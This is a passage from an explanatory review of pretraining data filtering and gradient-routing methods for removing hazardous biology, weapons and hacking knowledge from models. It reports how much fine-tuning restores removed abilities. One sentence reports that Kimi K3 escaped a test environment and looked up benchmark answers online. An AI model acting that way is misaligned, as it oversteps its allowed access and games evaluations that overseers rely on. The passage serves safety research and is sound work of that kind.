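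| Parameters | Tokens to undo document filtering | Tokens to undo token removal | Per million pretraining tokens (document, token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 58, 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 27, 40 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 12, 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 5, 11 |

As models grew, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell by more than nine-tenths as a share of pretraining, but by less than a quarter in absolute terms. For token removal, the absolute number rose. Some of the rise at the largest size may be due to a stricter filter, which removed 20% of tokens for that model and 15% for the others. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein models. They trained every size on the same amount of data, and the larger models needed a greater share of it to recover.

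An attacker needs very few tokens to undo the filter. Even the 230,000 tokens for the largest model amount to about seven steps of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, although that attack had a harder goal and a larger model to restore. Token removal multiplies the number of tokens needed by about two in one set of experiments and by nearly nine in the other, but in both cases undoing the filter still takes little training.

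### Refusing questions about a missing subject

One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about something dangerous to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford trace this argument to Jeff Wu's essay *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), about training a language model to be anti-racist. If the objection holds for hazardous knowledge, filtering the training data would make refusal training harder.

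Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while still following ordinary instructions, then tested them on new examples of both. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests only slightly more often. The model with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one.

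The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. This seems to depend partly on how the model learns to refuse, because the problem largely went away when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence. The model with token removal still did best in that version of the test.

Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy after token removal because the model only has to distinguish words it has learned to use from words it has not, and refuse when it sees an unfamiliar one. This could also explain the weaker results for document filtering, which leaves many medical words scattered through the remaining text and so makes that distinction less clear. Toxicity is different because the individual words of an insult also appear in harmless text, so the model can't rely on unfamiliar words to decide what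 to refuse. That may be why studies of toxic text have found that filtering makes models harder to control.

The explanation implies that a token-filtered model can recognise that a question belongs to the missing subject, but has trouble telling one part of that subject from another. The researchers confirmed this limit with their smallest models. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers, and the classifiers did substantially worse with token-filtered models than with unfiltered or document-filtered ones. A developer who removes several dangerous subjects could probably train the model to refuse all of them, but not to treat each one differently.

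The refusal test also left out the hardest cases. The ordinary requests were general instructions from which the researchers had removed medical questions, and they did not report refusals for harmless questions about biology. Those questions are the most likely to contain unfamiliar words, so a model that refuses whatever it doesn't recognise would make the most mistakes on them.

### Mislabelled tokens

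Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately reversed some of its decisions at random. If a classifier is right with probability a, and each decision is reversed with probability r, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − (1 − a)r.

With a = 0.89, reversing one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, but further errors mattered less when the filter was already poor. But real errors are unlikely to be random. A classifier may miss a whole topic or an unusual style of writing, and a model could then learn that material almost as if there were no filter.

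Experiments with document filters show the same sensitivity. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few stories. In their data, a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish would still have let through about 7 million tokens. Roland and colleagues left half their data unlabelled, so the filter could not remove hazardous documents from that half. The filtered model was as good on the subjects they were trying to remove as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the computation, a slowdown of less than 1.2.

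A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more tokens. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better as models grew, because larger models could learn the wanted subjects from the remaining tokens. But the extra filtering also made the models worse at everything.

Token classifiers can also be more accurate than the labels they are trained on. The researchers had a very small model label the data, then trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the small model at classifying tokens, but less accurate at classifying documents. Training token classifiers on weak labels could help where good labels are scarce, as they may be for weapons research. In the main experiments, though, the labels came from models far more capable than the ones the researchers were training, and a company training the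 most capable model available has no stronger model to label its data.

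## Confining knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Even a small share of mislabelled text can undo much of a filter's effect, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found for single tokens. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that may tolerate such mistakes. The developer keeps the hazardous text in the training data but reserves a small part of the network for what the model learns from it, and deletes that part after training. In 2025, Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM).

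### Which weights learn from which text

Training normally calculates a gradient for every weight and updates them all. Gradient routing uses the same loss but blocks some of these updates, depending on the training text.

In SGTM, the reserved weights are spread through every layer. In Shilov and colleagues' larger experiment, they were one of each layer's 32 attention heads, which let a token draw on earlier tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. That is about 2% of the layer's weights. The developer sorts the training text into three groups:

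| Group | Weights used to predict | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled safe | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose the subject to remove is biology, and a classifier correctly labels an article on mitochondria as biology. The model uses all its weights to predict the article, and training calculates the gradients for the reserved weights (g_reserved) and the remaining weights (g_rest) as usual. Training then sets g_rest to zero, so the article changes only the reserved weights.

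An unlabelled article about a medieval castle changes every weight, as in ordinary training. If the developer had labelled it safe, the model would have had to predict its text with the reserved weights set to zero, which trains the rest of the network to work without them.

Suppose the classifier files a biochemist's life story under biography, although the article explains how mitochondria release energy. The article goes into the unlabelled group, where it can change any weight. When the developer sets the reserved weights to zero at the end of training, whatever the rest of the network learned from it remains.

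### Why missed text may do little harm

Cloud and colleagues argue that the reserved weights will absorb much of what the model could learn from the biography. These weights have already been trained on labelled articles to predict words about mitochondria, and they are active when the model reads the biography. The model therefore gives many of the biology words a higher probability and has less to learn from them. If it gives the correct token a probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is −(1 − p). Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 makes this gradient nine times smaller, so the other weights tend to change less.

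In one of their experiments, they trained a 303-million-parameter model in which learning to predict the token "California" could affect only one of the numbers in the activations at the chosen layers. By the end of training, that number was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there.

Shilov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a model trained to confine Spanish to reserved weights. Unlabeled Spanish text changed those weights much more than English text did, but the two languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size, but they did not test this.

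For absorption to work, the reserved part has to be large enough to hold the knowledge, as the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* points out. It also has to be active when the model reads text that the labeling missed. If a developer wrongly labels biology text as safe, the reserved weights are off and the rest of the network learns from that text.

### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

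Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on their bilingual children's stories. The main model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens. They left varying shares of the Spanish text unlabelled and compared SGTM with filters that missed the same shares.

They measured how much Spanish got past the reserved weights as

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens.

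A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. A filter would have had to catch about 99.9% of the Spanish to do as well. Leakage stayed below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, equivalent to a filter catching more than 99%.

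These figures may be too favourable. Shilov and colleagues corrected for extremely low word probabilities in their other tests but not when they measured leakage, so some of the high loss may not reflect a lost ability in Spanish. They also chose at random which Spanish stories to leave unlabelled, and put none in the safe group, where absorption cannot work.

SGTM tolerates labelling errors, but it leaves the model worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, but the model's English was only about as good as the 99% filter model's had been four-fifths of the way through training.

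Shilov and colleagues also varied how often the classifier wrongly flagged English text. SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all the Spanish text, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80%. At most settings, though, filtering left the model with better English. A developer with a very accurate classifier therefore has little reason to use SGTM.

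### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a more realistic subject, biology, and with a real classifier in their Wikipedia experiment. The models trained on 3.7 billion tokens, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled each article with one topic, so biology in articles on other topics went unlabelled.

They compared SGTM with their two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed the neighbouring subjects. The table gives the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, as a share of what the full unfiltered run used:

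| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but its lead is uncertain. The researchers estimated these shares from four unfiltered models, the smallest of which used about 1.8% of the largest one's computation, so the 1% figure lies just below the range they measured.

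Shilov and colleagues estimate that SGTM reduces general knowledge, compared with an unfiltered model, by as much as losing 5% of the training computation would, though elsewhere they give the figure as 6%. The loss is larger compared with filtering. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps as the unfiltered model and spent the freed-up steps on other subjects, so they ended up with better general knowledge. By this measure, choosing SGTM over the weak filter would be equivalent to losing about 14% of the computation.

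The loss in neighbouring subjects is larger still. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM is nevertheless more selective, because at any given loss on those subjects it has a higher loss on biology than either filter. But this comparison uses checkpoints from throughout training, whereas a developer would choose between the finished models. Of those, the weakly filtered model is much better at medicine and chemistry and only slightly better at biology.

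### Fine-tuning the biology back in

The fine-tuning test in which filtering outlasted RMU also included SGTM. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step:

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU, but no longer than the strict filter. The 350 steps used about two-thirds as much biology text as the whole training set contained, so recovering the knowledge took a lot of biology text in this test.

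Some of SGTM's resistance to the attack might only reflect a weaker model. To check, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the SGTM model's level of general knowledge. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to reverse as the weak filter. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

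Resistance to fine-tuning is a reason to prefer SGTM to unlearning, but not to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi trained against the removed documents and got much more resistance than filtering alone provides. Like filtering, SGTM is probably vulnerable to a user who supplies the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect this but did not test it.

### One training run, several versions

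A developer who filters a subject out of the training data has to train another model to get a version with that knowledge. With gradient routing, the developer could give vetted researchers the full model and everyone else a copy with the reserved weights deleted.

In the main Wikipedia experiment, the full version, before deletion, was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the reserved part and let biology text update some of the shared weights, which raised that figure to 70%. But the model also kept more knowledge of biology after deletion, equivalent to 12% of the computation, compared with 5% for the weak filter.

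Roland and colleagues examined the same tradeoff in their own method, GRAM, which adds a separate module to the network for each hazardous subject. Text on a subject always updates its module and sometimes updates the general weights too. In a small model trained on children's stories, they varied how often it did so. They express the results as shares of the ordinary model's computation, as in the Wikipedia comparison:

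| How often a topic's text updates the general weights | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| Always | 104% | 89% | 97% |

The researchers gave an 800-million-parameter model modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They updated the general weights half the time. Switching each module on or off gives 16 possible versions. They compared five of these with five separately filtered models and found similar performance, with a fifth of the training compute. The GRAM versions also resisted fine-tuning about as well as the filtered models.

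A simpler way to get several versions is to train one model on filtered data and then train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each removed subject. Roland and colleagues found that this worked about as well as GRAM when all the labels were correct and only one adapter was on. Performance fell when several adapters were on at once, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

GRAM's other advantage was that it removed more of the targeted ability than filtering or adapters when half the labels were missing. A 400-million-parameter GRAM model was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% of the computation, compared with 85% for filtering or adapters. The GRAM model still kept much of the ability it was meant to lose. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* takes confinement further by giving each source in the training data its own set of removable neurons.

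### Larger models and less convenient errors

The largest SGTM model had 254 million parameters, too few for a meaningful score on a test such as WMDP. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and its results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. But those tests used complete labels, and the evidence that gradient routing tolerates labelling errors better than filtering comes from models of 400 million parameters or fewer. Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell as models grew, but only between 8 million and 64 million parameters.

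Errors that aren't random could also weaken absorption. If a classifier missed a whole topic, the reserved weights would have no labelled examples of it to learn from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

An early experiment gives some reason for optimism. Cloud and colleagues trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a reserved part of it. Deleting that part damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training and then briefly retrained it on two hazardous papers. Its loss on similar papers was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. The increase on similar papers was 0.171 even without counting the 20 tokens, so the reserved part had absorbed more than those words. But the remaining effect was small, and a topic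 the classifier had missed entirely might have less in common with the labelled text.

Developers would also need to know whether the knowledge stays confined after post-training, which Roland and colleagues did not test. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

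## Anthropic, gpt-oss and Evo 2: filters with small or reversible effects

Three other filters had smaller effects than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, or effects that fine-tuning could partly reverse. The year before it collaborated on GRAM, Anthropic used an ordinary document filter to try to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, August 2025). That same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model trained on less biology than usual. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had already published Evo 2, a genome model trained without data on human viruses.

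### Six ways to find a dangerous document

Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned terms from a list of dangerous names. Another learned from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to appear in harmful text. Two used a "canary", a language model that had either been trained on harmful documents or been given some in its prompt. If the canary predicted a document much better than an ordinary model did, the document probably resembled the harmful ones. The last two used language models to classify documents directly. One used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counts as harmful, and the other used a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

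The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model that doesn't refuse requests answered questions from WMDP. On these texts, Sonnet with written rules had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94.

Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers scanned it with the small model and tried two additions. Also flagging documents that matched the list of names made no consistent difference. Judging by the test scores, using Sonnet as a second step should have helped, but it made the filter useless. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data.

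Chen and colleagues suspect that the real documents were too different from the synthetic ones. Each synthetic document was a language model's answer to an exam question, whereas a real web page might describe a dangerous technique halfway through the history of a disease, or in a chemist's shorthand. A classifier that is nearly perfect on exam answers could easily miss it. The researchers also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, but that the small model could learn finer distinctions from examples. If Sonnet wrongly cleared documents that the small model had flagged, those documents would have gone back into the training data. That would explain why the filter had no effect, but not why scores rose. The rise may have been chance.

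### A third of a small margin

The researchers chose the small classifier on its own. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing earns 25%, so the margin over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a reduction of

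(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%.

Chen and colleagues lead with this figure. It is the right way to express the change, but readers can miss how little there was to remove. The filtered model got about three fewer questions right in every hundred. Each score has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 39%.

The unfiltered model was also a poor test of the filter, because its score of 33.7% means it had learned very little of what WMDP covers. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized. The filter reduced what this model learned, but the effect on a stronger model might be larger or smaller.

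To check for side effects, the researchers measured how well the models predicted prose and code, and tested them on mathematics, on MMLU as a whole and on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the selected threshold, none of these abilities fell significantly. When the filter was too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

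Chen and colleagues conclude that they can "effectively separate harmful from harmless data". That conclusion is generous, because their filter left two-thirds of the margin in place. They did not test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost ability, and they recommend that future work do so.

### Half the biology in gpt-oss

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, by reusing the weapons-related filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

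Wallace and colleagues tested whether this had worked by comparing the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that did about as well on general science and mathematics tests. They trained both models not to refuse, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology because OpenAI had not halved its biology data, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

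They offer two readings. One is that filtering the pretraining data did not easily improve safety. The other is that an attacker may not be able to improve gpt-oss quickly by training it on more biology data, since o4-mini had seen more and was no better. Both can be true, but the second offers little comfort, because it implies that filtering the data had little effect in the first place.

Halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. Suppose *n* documents contain a particular fact, and each has an even chance of staying in the data. The chance that the fact disappears altogether is

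(1/2)ⁿ,

which is 50% for a fact in one document, 3% for a fact in five and 0.1% for a fact in ten. Most facts that appear in several places will survive, and the model will just see them less often. It may also find them in other parts of the training data that OpenAI did not halve. The method should work best on obscure facts, but even there it leaves about half of those that appear only once. A filter that aims at a whole subject tries to bring *n* down to zero.

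The comparison is also a weak test of OpenAI's other filter. The only difference Wallace and colleagues mention between the two models' data is the halving. If o4-mini had gone through the same weapons-related filters, comparing it with gpt-oss could not show what those filters did. The models probably also differed in other ways that could have hidden a small effect. Chen and colleagues' paired models avoid this problem.

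### The worst-case version of gpt-oss

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made versions that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a leading closed model at the time, on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and lower on the rest. The two models did about equally well on average on four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, although SecureBio judged o3 more reliable and thorough overall.

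OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" level in either area. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of the best open-weight models then available. They had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so the true gap was probably smaller. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

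METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

These results are weak evidence about the filter's effect, since OpenAI did not report the same tests on a version of gpt-oss trained without it. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might have made the model more capable than their fine-tuning did. O'Brien and colleagues had tested their filter by fine-tuning on the kind of text it removed. The gpt-oss tests were a serious attempt to find out how dangerous the model could become, but they left out this attack, which would have shown how much the filter contributed.

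### A genome model without human viruses

Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence instead of the next word. The Arc Institute trained it on genomes from all domains of life but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants). It kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Anyone can download the model.

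Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that the exclusion made the model worse at predicting human viruses. When the developers tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". The exclusion did not prevent useful work on bacteriophages. Of 285 designs the developers tested, 16 reproduced and inhibited the growth of the target bacteria, a step towards new treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections.

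In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing ability and found that it partly could. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. A model that gives each of DNA's four letters an equal chance has a perplexity of 4. On human viruses left out of the fine-tuning, the original model's median perplexity was 3.83, hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on other human viruses lowered it to 3.55. But a control model fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and with only 12 viruses in the test, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant.

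The second test was to identify mutations that help the virus behind Covid-19 escape antibodies. The score is the probability that a model ranks a mutation that does this above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, while the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. Fine-tuning did restore an ability the developers had tried to exclude, but only weakly. An existing specialist tool scored 0.8, so anyone wanting these predictions would have had little reason to use the altered model.

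*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that Evo 2's recovery after fine-tuning depended on how closely the viruses were related. After fine-tuning on other species in the same genus, Evo 2 soon predicted an unseen species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. It did much worse on an unseen genus. In one of the two virus families, average perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the level for harmless DNA, and in the other it did not fall significantly.

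Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts the effects of mutations in human viruses. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16. This is still low, but it is close to the result for a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. Simple classifiers could also extract some of this information from Evo 2's activations without fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had learned part of it from other organisms.

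GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* cites both studies and concludes that this kind of filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. That seems right for Evo 2, though neither study shows that a fine-tuned version could design a working virus. Black and colleagues did not test what their model could generate, and they warn that average scores may be the wrong measure of danger. A malicious user can tolerate many failures, and a model that predicts viruses badly on average might still produce an occasional workable design. They therefore call for tests sensitive enough to rule out particular harms.

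### Whether a filter can spare legitimate biology

Anthropic has since decided against relying on data filtering to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. It acknowledges that filtering has an advantage few other safeguards share, because nobody can extract knowledge a model doesn't have, even by jailbreaking it or stealing its weights. But when the company removed only material directly about such weapons, the effect was fairly small, and broader filters gave mixed results. Anthropic expects that an effective filter would have to remove so much biology and chemistry that its models would be much less useful to scientists. It also expects filters to matter less as models get better at researching with search engines and other tools.

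Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that this account omits most of the information needed to judge it. He asked how much legitimate knowledge the models lost for each reduction in hazardous ability, whether the filter was a simple word list or something more elaborate, and whether Anthropic ran the broader experiments or extrapolated from smaller ones. He also asked what replaced the removed documents. In his team's work, replacing them with more general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge, so a developer who skipped this step might blame the filter for an avoidable loss.

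O'Brien agrees that it will be hard to make simple filters precise. He suggests that a company could work around this by training one filtered model and then making two versions. Most people would get the filtered version, while registered biologists would get one trained further on the removed material. The plan works only if a model can readily learn the missing subject later, which is a weakness of filtering as a safeguard.

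The published results don't settle the dispute, because they mostly measure school and college biology. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss there, and *Deep Ignorance* found little, but neither tested whether a filtered model could help a virologist interpret a failed experiment, which is closer to the usefulness Anthropic worries about losing. The loss of useful knowledge may also rise steeply as a filter becomes more thorough. Removing a third of a small margin over guessing caused almost no such loss, but removing most of a strong model's knowledge might cause more. The problem is sharper for genome models because the ability to model human viruses could also help researchers design vaccines in a pandemic, as Black and colleagues point out.

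The argument about search tools depends on who controls the model. If a company can reliably stop a model from using hazardous information it finds online, the same safeguard should stop the model from using what it learned in training, so filtering adds little. O'Brien's case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers cannot count on such a safeguard staying in place.

### What might explain the stronger results

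Anthropic's result is closer to the one in *Deep Ignorance* than it first appears. O'Brien calls the results similar in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. His team's filters removed a little under half of the margin over guessing on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with a third in Anthropic's test.

Some of the remaining difference is probably due to how completely each filter removed its target material. O'Brien and colleagues aimed their filter closely at the WMDP questions and accepted many false alarms, whereas Anthropic chose a threshold that left other abilities intact. Incomplete removal also seems the best explanation for the gpt-oss result, since OpenAI deliberately kept half of the material in the biology datasets it cut. But it cannot explain the Evo 2 result. Viral genomes are labelled by species, so the developers could exclude them far more cleanly than anyone can exclude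 a subject from web text, yet fine-tuning still restored some of the ability.

The type of data matters more in that case. An attacker restoring a language model's knowledge has to assemble suitable documents, but public databases already hold the sequences missing from a genome model's training data, in a form ready for training. Related viruses also share much of their genetic sequence, so a model can learn about one from another. Facts in a technical paper are often more isolated, and a model can't work out from how one virus spreads which laboratory method works on a different one.

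Model size is harder to assess. The lack of a large effect in gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters, doesn't contradict the finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering became more effective as models grew. That finding came from removing a subject as thoroughly as possible, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In Anthropic's experiment, size may have mattered mainly by limiting what the test could detect, as the unfiltered model had only 8.7 points to lose.

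The tests also measured different things. WMDP tests knowledge of specific facts, while in many of OpenAI's biology tests a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure or explain why an experiment failed. A model can do part of that by reasoning from general biology, which OpenAI had reduced but not removed. In some of these tests, the models could also look up facts missing from their training data on the web. The same filter could therefore cause a clear drop on WMDP and almost none on OpenAI's tests.

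## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing cyberattack material from an open model

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than seven times as many as the largest K2-Horizon model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that in early November the company put the new model's weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

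### What Moonshot removed, and why

During post-training, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to some security text in the general midtraining data and some security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Removing a reinforcement-learning task takes away practice rather than reading material, but it still counts as data filtering here because the developer is choosing what the model learns from. But the removal came late. K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford's filter was far less effective when it started partway through training, and Moonshot seems to have started filtering even later.

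Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the company had to act before the release. Kimi K3 had also drawn scrutiny in August, when it escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from extending the frontier of hacking ability. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that these abilities should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Because this limit is relative to closed models, Moonshot could release models with more hacking ability under the same principle as closed models improve.

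### A sixth of the improvement

Moonshot's test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has to make the program run code of the model's choosing, with the usual protections switched on, and it gets three attempts. The last column gives the number of tasks each score would represent if the test had 21 tasks:

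| Model | Tasks solved | Out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

Without the removal, the extra training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removal withheld

(90.5 − 81.0) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 = 17%

of that improvement, or about a sixth.

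Even this may overstate how much the test shows. Moonshot has not published the test, but 21 is the smallest number of tasks that could produce all four scores. If the test had 21 tasks, the model completed two fewer after the removal, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much. A test with 42 tasks would also fit the scores, but a difference of four tasks would still be weak evidence.

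The three attempts push the other way, because they give a weaker model more chances to catch up. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved a share *s* of the tasks in three attempts would succeed on a single attempt with probability

1 − (1 − s)^(1/3).

That comes to 13% for Kimi K3, 54% for the version without the removal and 43% for the released model. By this measure, the removal prevented more than a quarter of the improvement. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the figure is only a rough guide, but a single-attempt score would have been more informative.

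The removal looks less important for public safety when K3.1 Pro is compared with an open model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. By Moonshot's numbers, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from just above DeepSeek's model to just below it. Someone who wanted slightly more help with exploits than K3.1 Pro gives could have used DeepSeek's model instead.

It is also unclear how much the removal reduced the model's useful ability, because there is no ordinary coding score for a version that kept the material. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so any loss still left it close to the leading models. The removal is more likely to have weakened the model at defensive work, because checking old code for flaws, which Moonshot gives as a benefit of open access, takes much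 of the same skill as attacking it.

### Why most of the skill survived

Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack and that the ability came from broad coding data. The claim that the training wasn't deliberate is hard to reconcile with the security tasks in the reinforcement learning. But broad coding data is a good explanation for the result, since the released model scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3 after Moonshot had removed the security material.

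Much of writing an exploit is ordinary programming. The model has to read unfamiliar code, work out which inputs reach a certain function, run the program, see why it crashed and try again. Programmers do the same to fix bugs, so any large collection of coding tasks gives a model practice at it.

A small gain in general reliability can also greatly increase a model's success rate on long tasks. If an exploit takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, with no chance to correct mistakes, it finishes with probability *q*²⁰. That is 36% when *q* is 0.95 and 82% when *q* is 0.99, which happen to be close to the scores of Kimi K3 and the released K3.1 Pro. A model could improve that much by making fewer mistakes, without learning anything new about security.

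Tests of the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, also suggest that general skill carries over to cyberattacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks than the open models Irregular had tested before. The model kept track of where it was in an attack, interpreted the output of its tools correctly and recovered when an approach failed. An agent needs the same abilities to move a company's database to a new server. However, Irregular did not vary the training data, so its findings are consistent with this idea but can't prove it.

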